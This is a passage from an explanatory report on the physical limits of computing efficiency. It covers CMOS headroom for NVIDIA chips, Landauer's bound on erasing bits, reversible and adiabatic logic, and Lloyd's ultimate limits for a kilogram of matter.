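Adding the two middle values gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. In many draws, one of the two energies is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total, which lowers the typical efficiency. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Each operation would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's bound, largely because it takes hundreds of switches.

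### Headroom in 2023 and 2026

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare it with the four-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as it does in long multiplication. A 16-bit operation then uses sixteen times as much energy as a four-bit one, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

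They give the doubling time since 2000 as 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s. A tenfold error in the limit would move that date by nine years, and their own factor of five would move it by about six.

The same calculation works for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 2.52 × 10¹⁸ four-bit operations per second, not counting multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. It lists the rack's maximum design power, including other processors and networking, as 227 kilowatts. This is a planning figure, and actual use may be lower. For the chip alone, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports 2.3 kilowatts.

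| Hardware | Power | Number format | Operations per joule | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 700 W | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 |
| Rubin chip | 2.3 kW | 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170 |
| Rubin chip | 2.3 kW | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310 |
| Rubin rack | 227 kW | 16-bit | 1.3 × 10¹² | 230 |
| Rubin rack | 227 kW | 4-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 420 |

The four-bit rows are the better guide because they need no conversion between formats. Going from 16 bits to four makes Rubin about nine times faster, not the sixteen times that the square law predicts, because that law holds only for multiplication. The energy for adding or moving numbers rises roughly in proportion to their length. At one doubling every 2.7 years, headroom of 310 to 420 times would last 22 to 24 years, until about 2050.

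Dally describes a small NVIDIA test chip that has already come much closer, performing 95.6 trillion four-bit operations per joule, within a factor of about 50 of the estimated limit. It helped that half of the input numbers were zeros and that the chip ran at only 0.46 volts. Energy scales with the square of the voltage, so the chip used about a fifth of the energy it would need at its maximum of 1.05 volts. But its clock ranges from 1,760 megahertz down to 152, so it probably runs about twelve times slower at its most efficient setting than at its fastest.

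A buyer who wanted the same total speed would need about twelve times as many chips. In 2023 the extra chips would have cost far more than the electricity they saved. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Unless chips become much cheaper or electricity much scarcer, companies may stop well short of the most efficient design that physics allows.

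### Shorter numbers and specialised circuits

AI chips have improved much faster than their transistors. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in a 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that the speed of a single NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) had risen about 5,000-fold in twelve years. The factors below come from that talk, except the one for complex instructions, which comes from his 2023 slides.

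| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 3 |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Two large chips in each GPU | 2 |
| All together | 4,800 |

The two large chips make the GPU faster but no more efficient. Shorter numbers save energy, but at four bits there is little left to remove. By the square law, two-bit numbers would save another factor of four, and no number can be shorter than one bit. Fewer bits also make the arithmetic less accurate. NVIDIA partly compensates by giving each small group of numbers its own scale, and Dally says its four-bit format is about as accurate as an ordinary six-bit one.

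Chip designers have already achieved nearly all the energy savings that complex instructions can provide. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices spreads the same overhead over 128 operations. In NVIDIA's current GPUs the overhead is down to about 11%, so removing it entirely would save only another tenth of the energy.

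Manufacturing contributed the remaining factor of three. Dally measured this gain by performance per watt, so the result is close to the improvement in the transistors and wires themselves. Tripling in twelve years means doubling every 7.6 years. Wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three over the same period, so energy fell roughly in proportion to length, as the Dennard scaling table predicts at constant voltage.

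By that rule, future gains from shrinking will be small. TSMC's planned 30% rise in logic density by 2029 corresponds to shrinking lengths by about 12%, and the energy per operation would fall by about the same percentage. New transistor designs and somewhat lower voltages could reduce the energy further.

The H100's tenfold overhead in transistors suggests that circuit designers could still build a more specialised chip that is several times as efficient, and NVIDIA's test chip supports this. But a chip that can do only one kind of arithmetic becomes less useful when AI methods change, and designers can remove this overhead only once.

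### The latest efficiency trends

Published growth rates for AI chips combine these sources. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every three years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covered only leading chips and found a doubling every two years.

The most recent fit shows an even faster decline. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, divided the rated power of NVIDIA's data-centre chips by their peak speed to get the energy per operation. For 16-bit operations, it fell by about 31% a year, halving every two years or slightly less. For the shortest number format each chip supports, it fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months.

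Their 16-bit figures also show efficiency improving more slowly. A trillion operations took 14.1 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years, when NVIDIA introduced matrix instructions, and about threefold in the next four. At its reported power, Rubin takes about 0.58 joules, more than the B200.

Rubin's designers had other priorities. According to NVIDIA, Rubin trains in four-bit arithmetic at 35 petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second), up from 10 for the previous generation, while the speed of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic fell from 40 to 33 teraFLOPS (10¹²). The 16-bit result is therefore weak evidence about the transistors, but it shows how much of the recent progress depends on the choice of number format.

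The energy efficiency of Google's chips has improved unevenly. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report a 29-fold rise in peak performance per watt between 2017 and 2025. Half of the final speed comes from switching to 8-bit numbers. Without that switch, the gain is about fifteenfold, or a doubling every two years. Efficiency rose by only 6% between the 2021 and 2023 models, then 5.6-fold with the next model.

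Peak figures can overstate the efficiency of a chip that is often idle until data arrives. Jouppi and colleagues also report the emissions from electricity per operation performed. Before accounting for purchases of clean energy, these emissions fell from 793 grams of carbon dioxide per 10¹⁸ operations for the 2021 model to 195 grams for the 2025 model. If the electricity was equally clean throughout, efficiency in use rose about fourfold, again doubling about every two years.

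The energy efficiency of scientific supercomputers, which the main rankings test with 64-bit arithmetic, has almost stopped improving. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best measured efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years. In June 2026 the leader reached 73.3 billion, according to Exame's *Mais de 80% dos supercomputadores mais rápidos do mundo* (2026), a gain of 12% in about three years. The ten most efficient machines were the same in November, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports. Progress has slowed partly because most new chips now go to AI data centres and only 27 machines were new to the list of 500.

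When CMOS reaches its limit therefore depends mostly on which trend continues. Rubin's 310-fold headroom at four bits is about 8.3 doublings.

| Trend that continues from 2026 | Doubling time | Years until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips, each at its shortest format | 1.3 years | 10 |
| Google chips, without the switch to 8 bits | 2.1 years | 17 |
| Computers in general since 2000 | 2.7 years | 22 |
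| Manufacturing alone | 7.6 years | 63 |

The ten-year figure is the least plausible, because that trend relied on shorter numbers and the limit already assumes four-bit numbers. If circuit designers also run out of large savings, the pace should slow towards the one in the last row. Efficiency would then rise slowly for decades, with no clear moment when it reached the limit. Once it stopped rising, every further doubling of computing would double electricity use.

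Other kinds of hardware could go beyond this limit. Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes carbon nanotube wires, optical connections, reversible circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* argues that further progress will require new devices and materials, and proposes chips that combine digital and analogue signals and communicate sparingly, as the brain does. Dally said in the 2026 talk that computing without silicon was not yet competitive.

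## Landauer's bound on erasing a bit, and chips that avoid erasing

The estimate of the CMOS floor leaves out reversible chips, whose steps can all be undone. They could in principle go below that floor, because thermodynamics sets a minimum heat for erasing information but not for the rest of a computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this minimum in 1961.

### Where kT ln 2 comes from

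One bit could be stored in a box that holds a single gas particle and has a removable wall across the middle. The bit is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means putting the particle on the left, using the same procedure whichever side it started on.

First take out the wall, so that the particle can wander through the whole box. Then push a piston slowly in from the right until it reaches the middle, and put the wall back. The particle keeps hitting the piston and exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume in which it can move. Adding up pressure times change in volume while V halves gives the work:

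∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The box stays at the temperature of its surroundings, so the particle ends with the same average energy as before and all the work leaves as heat.

Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states a system might be in. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q adds Q/T to their entropy, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, whatever method is used to erase the bit.

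At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A memory at a lower temperature of T kelvin can release less heat, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat out. Even an ideal refrigerator needs (300 − T)/T joules of work for each joule it removes, which brings the minimum total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| Temperature | Heat per erased bit (joules) | Ideal cooling work per joule of heat | Total per bit (joules) |
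|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 7.4 × 10⁻²² | 2.9 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 4.15 K | 4.0 × 10⁻²³ | 71 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.01 K | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 30,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |

Cold hardware can still be worthwhile if it gets closer to the bound than warm hardware does. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory that can flip a bit at −269 °C using an estimated five times the Landauer limit in energy. Its claimed advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million. The energy needed to run an ideal refrigerator would reduce that to about 14,000, and real refrigerators need several times more energy than ideal ones.

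### Testing the bound

Antoine Bérut and colleagues were the first to measure heat this small, in 2012, using a one-bit memory made from a microscopic bead in liquid. Laser light held the bead in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that the average heat approached kT ln 2 as the erasure became slower. The heat varies widely between single runs because the liquid's molecules jostle the bead.

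Bérut's group could not fully control the shape of the trap, so some erasures failed. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives the slow-erasure limit in such partial erasures as 0.13 to 0.49 kT, below the 0.69 kT of the full bound. This is no violation, because an erasure that works only with probability r removes less entropy. Its minimum cost is

kT × [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

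which is 0.13 kT at 75% success and 0.49 kT at 95%. In 2014 another group used a trap in which a computer tracked the particle and kept correcting the force on it. That gave full control, and the cost of complete erasure came out at the bound. In 2016 a test on nanomagnets, which are closer to real memory, found 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, 44% above the minimum.

In some memories, erasing a bit can take less energy than kT ln 2. If the left side of the box is twice as large as the right, resetting a random bit to 0 gives the particle more room on average, and the minimum falls to half the usual value. The saving is lost later, because writing a 1 squeezes the particle into the smaller side.

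An experimenter can also change the memory's effective temperature. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026), slow erasures used an average energy equal to the bound when a feedback circuit switched at the right moment. Deliberately delaying the switching lowered the effective temperature and reduced the energy used to 78% of the bound. The opposite setting raised the effective temperature and increased the energy used to 120% of the bound. The feedback circuit also needs power, so the total energy used did not fall below the bound.

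Researchers have since tested the bound on quantum systems. A 2018 experiment quickly erased bits stored in molecular magnets at 1 kelvin, using close to the minimum energy. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) cites a test on a single atom and a 2025 test on a system of many quantum particles. It concludes that the bound is the same for quantum and classical bits, but the energy actually used differs. Some of the theoretical work it cites finds that quantum fluctuations make the bound harder to approach in a limited time.

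### Why fast erasure costs more

The bound assumes that erasure can take as long as it likes. Dragging a bead a distance d through liquid in a time τ means pushing against a friction force of γd/τ, where γ is the drag coefficient. The extra work is therefore about

γd²/τ

so doing the job twice as fast doubles the extra heat. For a bead two microns wide in water, moving one micron, γd² is about 4.6 kT seconds. An erasure lasting five seconds wastes about 0.9 kT, more than the bound itself, and one lasting fifty seconds wastes about 0.09 kT. In 2020 Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed that an extra cost proportional to 1/τ remains even if the experimenter chooses the best possible way to move the bead.

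A smaller memory can be erased much faster for the same wasted energy. Shrinking both the bead and the distance a thousandfold makes γd² a billion times smaller, which would cut the erasure time to about fifty nanoseconds. Less friction also helps, up to a point. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines a memory with so little friction that a fast erasure ends before heat can escape. The memory then warms up like air in a bicycle pump, which makes it harder to compress.

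### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic erases information at almost every step. If an AND gate outputs 0, its two inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) counts the loss as the logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. For an AND gate that is log₂(4/2), or one bit.

A reversible gate has a different output for every input, so it loses nothing. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and flips the third if the first two are both 1:

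| Input (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

When c is 0, the third output is a AND b, and the first two outputs preserve the inputs a and b. When c is 1, the third output is the opposite of a AND b, and engineers can build any logic circuit from that operation alone. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs.

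However, the preserved inputs pile up as unwanted data, and erasing them would release as much heat as the gates had saved. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. Works in Progress describes his three-step method. The machine first computes the answer and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to blanks and leaves only the input and the copied answer.

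This doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory for the entire history. A programmer can save memory by working in segments, undoing early segments and recomputing them later. To advance two segments and clear the middle result, the computer runs the first segment forwards, the second forwards, and then the first backwards, which makes three runs. Repeating this at ten levels covers 2¹⁰, or 1,024, segments with only about eleven saved results in memory at once, but it takes 3¹⁰ runs, about 58 times as many as running each segment once.

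Many tasks don't need such a general recipe. Demaine and colleagues calculated how much extra time and memory particular algorithms need to avoid erasing bits, ignoring constant factors. A standard search through a network can be fully reversible with no increase in either. Making one common method of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of V points fully reversible raises the number of stored words from V² to V³, which for a thousand points means a billion words instead of a million. For a related method, they found a partly reversible version that keeps the memory at V² words and erases 1/V as many bits as the ordinary version.

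### Recovering the charge

Avoiding erasure saves energy only if the circuit can recover what it would otherwise have lost. An ordinary chip connects a gate of capacitance C straight to a supply at voltage V, and charging it wastes ½CV² however good the wires are. In adiabatic circuits, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time T, so that there is never much voltage across the transistor. The current is CV/T, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

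(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

Taking twice as long to charge the circuit halves the energy loss. The supply voltage then falls gradually and the charge flows back, usually into a resonator, a circuit in which energy oscillates.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains why such circuits need reversible logic long before chips approach Landauer's bound. Charge can flow back only along a path that the logic holds open, and the circuit needs the old information to select that path. If the information is gone, the charge drains away and the circuit loses about CV² of energy, roughly a million times kT ln 2 in present chips.

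Real circuits have two further losses, so the energy per cycle is approximately

E(T) = (RC/T) × CV² + E₀ + P × T

Here E₀ is a fixed loss that slower switching doesn't reduce, and P is the power lost to leakage. A slower circuit leaks for longer, so slowing down eventually increases the total energy lost. The loss is smallest when T is √(RC × CV²/P). Cutting leakage a hundredfold would make this T ten times longer and the sum of the first and last terms ten times smaller, but E₀ would stay the same.

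A simulation on a fairly modern process suggests that E₀ matters most. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) compared adiabatic gates with ordinary ones made from TSMC's 16-nanometre transistors. If the first term were the only loss, slowing the clock from 3 gigahertz to 100 megahertz should cut losses thirtyfold. But at best, the simplest gate used only 5.2 times less energy than its ordinary equivalent, a small multiplier 4.9 times less, and a circuit that compares two four-bit numbers 2.1 times less. Below a certain voltage, the transistor that returns the charge switches off, and the remaining charge is lost.

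Even these gains depend on the assumption that every ordinary gate switches in every cycle. Adiabatic gates charge and discharge every cycle, but only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical ordinary circuit switch in a given cycle. At that rate, the ordinary version of the simplest gate would use about half as much energy as the adiabatic one. Thornton therefore recommends adiabatic logic for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, not for general-purpose processors.

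The gains also exclude the energy used by the circuit that generates the rising and falling voltage. Łukowski and colleagues designed one that draws 1.3 milliwatts at 3 gigahertz and can drive about a thousand simple gates without much distortion. That is 0.44 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per gate in each cycle, roughly four times the energy the simplest gate lost at its best setting. They did not fully optimise this circuit, but at present it would cancel the saving.

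### What the test chips have achieved

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips since the 1990s. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product, according to the engineer Erik DeBenedictis in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). He calls this a potentially infinite loop, in which each new project reaches the same milestone and stops.

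The best-known current attempt is by Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in London in 2021. Its first chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Ice River used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures such results by a recovery factor, which is the energy the logic handles in a cycle divided by the energy it loses. The fraction recovered is one minus the inverse of this factor, so an ordinary chip, with a factor of 1, recovers none. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the factors measured for a chip running at 500 megahertz.

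| Case | Recovery factor | Energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip | 1 | 0% |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Prediction from simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Long-term goal | 4,000 | 99.975% |

The adder is the more relevant result because it does some computing. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. In September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) called the component promising but added that more demonstrators must follow. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

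Vaire hopes to reach the 4,000-fold gain in ten to fifteen years, according to Boing Boing (2025). Starting from the adder's 1.41, that would take about 11.5 doublings, or one every ten to sixteen months. Even in the best decades of Koomey's law, with a whole industry working on them, ordinary computers took about 19 months per doubling.

### The case for and against

Supporters argue that there is no alternative to reversible computing. Michael Frank, who built reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s and now works for Vaire, gave a talk called *Reversible Computing* (2021) while working for Sandia National Laboratories. Its subtitle calls the approach the only future for general digital computing. If a chip as efficient as Rubin became 4,000 times more efficient, it would pass the estimated CMOS floor by a factor of about 13. At one doubling every 2.7 years, that factor of 13 would extend the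 efficiency trend by about ten years.

The critics' objections are practical: leakage, fixed losses, complicated clocks, larger circuits, slow operation and a lack of design tools. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Vaire concedes that its chips need slightly more area and have a lower top speed. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

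DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle has been the inductor, the coil that stores energy in the resonator. Engineers rate inductors by a quality factor Q, and a coil loses about 2π/Q of its stored energy each cycle. Łukowski and colleagues assumed a Q of 20, at which the coil loses about 31%, so improving the logic could not raise energy recovery much above 70%. Superconducting inductors lose far less but need cooling. DeBenedictis calculates that one superconducting layer could power the control chip of a quantum computer, which is already cold, but a leading AI chip would need hundreds of layers.

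Slow operation matters less for AI than for most programs, because many processors can share the work. Running more reversible chips at a lower speed saves energy overall (Quanta Magazine, 2025). At half speed, each step loses half as much energy, so two chips do the work of one for half the power. But at the 2023 prices used earlier, a second H100 would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Reversible chips would have to be much cheaper than that, or electricity much more expensive, before many buyers chose to run them slowly.

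### A limit on erasing and learning

Landauer's bound therefore limits how many bits a machine can erase per joule, but it doesn't set an absolute limit on computing, because a reversible machine can perform any number of steps for each bit it erases. A reversible machine still has to erase some bits. Correcting errors caused by noise means discarding the record of what went wrong, and a machine with limited memory eventually has to clear old results.

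Takahashi and Hayashi apply the bound to learning systems in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). They count how many new bits about its environment a system stores in memory. If the system keeps reusing the same memory, it can gain at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at room temperature. A system with an endless supply of blank memory could escape this limit by copying data reversibly into the blanks, so they insist on counting the energy used to prepare the blanks.

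The learning limit is far too low to explain how much energy training uses. Even if every bit of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters stored something new, the minimum heat would be about 46 billionths of a joule. Nearly all the energy goes into the arithmetic of training, which the bound doesn't restrict if the hardware is reversible.

For such hardware, the number of devices becomes the main constraint. If N devices each perform f steps per second and lose energy cf per step, where c is a constant, the total power is P = cNf². The number of steps per second is then

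Nf = √(PN/c)

With power fixed, computing can keep growing by adding devices until leakage and fixed losses dominate, but each doubling of computing takes four times as many devices. If density doubles every ten years, as in TSMC's roadmap, fitting four times as many devices on a given area of silicon would take twenty years.

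## The most that one kilogram of matter could compute

Reversible hardware could take any number of steps for each bit it erases, but its speed would still be limited. A machine needs energy to change state quickly, even if it recovers all of that energy afterwards. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd used this fact to calculate that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, whatever its technology.

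### How energy limits speed

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty relation between energy and time. He concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For one kilogram, Bremermann's limit is 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation, but a later, better-justified theorem gave a similar figure.

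Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how soon a quantum system can reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement could always tell apart from the starting state. Turning a 0 into a 1 is an example. Suppose that a system is in an equal superposition of two states with energies 0 and 2E, so that its average energy is E. Each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by h, so the higher-energy part gains 2E/h cycles per second on the other. The system reaches an orthogonal state once that part is half a cycle ahead, which takes h/4E seconds.

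No other state with the same average energy gets there sooner. If the system has energy Eₙ with probability pₙ, its overlap with its starting state after a time t has two parts, which are (apart from a sign) the averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ), where ħ is h/2π. Both must be zero for the two states to be orthogonal. For any x of zero or more,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Setting x to Eₙt/ħ and averaging gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. So t is at least h/4E, and the system can make at most 4E/h such changes per second, a result known as the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

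One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit of 4E/h is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second, four times Bremermann's figure. This limit applies to a system that alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can change at most half as fast. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total rate, because each processor's maximum speed is proportional to its share of the energy.

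Present chips are far below the limit, partly because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms. They also use the remaining energy slowly. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. That much energy would allow 6 × 10¹⁷ changes per second, about 300 million times the clock rate of an H100. By contrast, Lloyd points out that early quantum computers, which stored each bit in the spin of a single nucleus, already flipped bits as fast as the small energy of those spins allowed.

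### How entropy limits memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, which equals its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. To estimate the maximum for one kilogram in one litre, Lloyd assumed that all the mass had turned into radiation, which spreads the energy over an enormous number of states. A litre of radiation with 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy has a temperature of 590 million kelvin. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, enough for 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

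At that temperature, no solid, liquid or ordinary gas can exist. A machine that used all its possible memory would be a fireball of radiation and plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Its operator would have to know and control its exact state, which would look like random heat to anyone else. Lloyd's estimate of the memory limit includes only photons. Other particles would raise it slightly, since even ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would increase it only tenfold.

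The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit, which doesn't depend on what the system contains. A sphere of radius R and energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's figure for radiation. The bound is proportional to the radius, so compressing the machine lowers it. At a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, the kilogram becomes a black hole and its entropy equals the bound, at 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. That is about 4.8 petabytes, or roughly the capacity of 200 of today's larger hard drives.

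The advantage of squeezing the machine would be faster communication between its parts. In the one-litre machine, each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or about ten billion times while light crossed the machine, so distant parts would have to work almost independently. In a black hole, a signal could travel around the edge in about the time a bit takes to flip, which would suit calculations in which every step depends on the one before.

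A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Its users would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed it and read the answer from the radiation it gave off. Reilly and Lloyd now doubt that this is feasible. A record of errors would fill the black hole's memory unless there were fewer than about one error in 10¹⁵ operations. Unscrambling the radiation might also be as hard as breaking a strong code.

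### Errors and heat

A computer must get rid of its errors, and the discarded information leaves as heat. Lloyd calculated that the fireball, a ten-centimetre cube at 590 million kelvin, could radiate about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second from its surface. At full speed, the machine could therefore tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. It would also give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need energy supplied at the same rate to keep running. In less than a nanosecond, the energy supplied would equal the machine's entire mass-energy.

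A machine that someone could keep in a room would have to run much more slowly. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that errors add entropy of about ε log(1/ε) per operation, where ε is the chance of an error in each operation. If one operation in ten billion goes wrong, each error adds about 35 bits, mostly the 33 bits needed to specify which operation it was. Discarding 35 bits at room temperature releases at least 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or an average of at least 10⁻²⁹ joules per operation. With a kilowatt of cooling, the machine could therefore perform at most 10³² operations per second, even if all its other steps were reversible. The limit on cooling would reduce its speed by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸.

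Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, or about 10²⁵ bits in total. The electrical forces between particles would let each bit change about 10¹⁵ times per second, giving 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. With a kilowatt of cooling at room temperature, this machine would have to make fewer than one error in about 10¹⁸ operations. Reading its whole memory at a trillion bits per second would take about 300,000 years.

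### The gap in years

How far present hardware is from the physical limit depends on what counts as one operation. NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second. If each adder in a four-bit multiplier counts as about five gates, one four-bit operation takes roughly a hundred elementary operations. If the chip with its package and cooling plate weighs about a kilogram, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ elementary operations per second per kilogram.

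| Limit for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doublings left | Years at 2 years per doubling | Years at 10 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW of cooling, one error in 10¹⁰ | 10³² | 45 | 89 | 450 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 71 | 143 | 710 |
| All mass turned into energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 107 | 214 | 1,070 |

A tenfold error in the starting point would change these times by about 7 years in the faster case and 33 years in the slower one. Lloyd estimated in 2000 that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap, which agrees well with the 214 years left now.

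The exponent k in the growth equation affects how long growth can last more than the choice of limit does. If k = 0.1 and the first doubling takes two years, growth would reach the lowest of the three limits in about 28 years and the highest in about 30. If growth were hyperbolic, a limit eighteen orders of magnitude higher would therefore let it continue for only another year or two.

### Does energy really limit speed?

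Lloyd's calculation treats each logical operation as a change to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer doesn't have to work this way. Jordan's design has a built-in clock that counts the program's steps. The clock is in a superposition of many readings, like a long wave moving along a track.

For a program of G steps, the wave is about G steps long, and at least G idle steps come before and after the program. The whole wave starts in the first idle stretch and ends in the last one. After moving forward one step, the wave still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however long the program is. The timing of any one step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in order because their timings are linked. In one version,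 the machine has at least an 88% chance of finishing the program.

The whole program takes about the minimum time the Margolus–Levitin theorem allows for flipping a single bit. The theorem still holds because it limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state, and a computation can take many steps between one such state and the next.

This doesn't make unlimited speed possible. In Jordan's design, running faster on a fixed amount of energy requires stronger forces between the parts, and it is an open question whether any design can avoid this. Jordan also leaves open whether such a machine could withstand noise. Physical limits other than energy may also restrict speed. If bits have a minimum spacing and signals have a maximum speed, an operation on two neighbouring bits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. With bits 0.2 nanometres apart, about the distance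 between atoms, light takes 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. For 10²⁵ bits, that allows about 10⁴³ operations per second, a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a much smaller example, in which a single quantum bit, or qubit, can solve a particular problem faster than the limit allows a classical machine with the same resources. It again uses states that are not orthogonal. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports Jordan's conclusion that a realistic bound must also include the density of information and the speed of signals.

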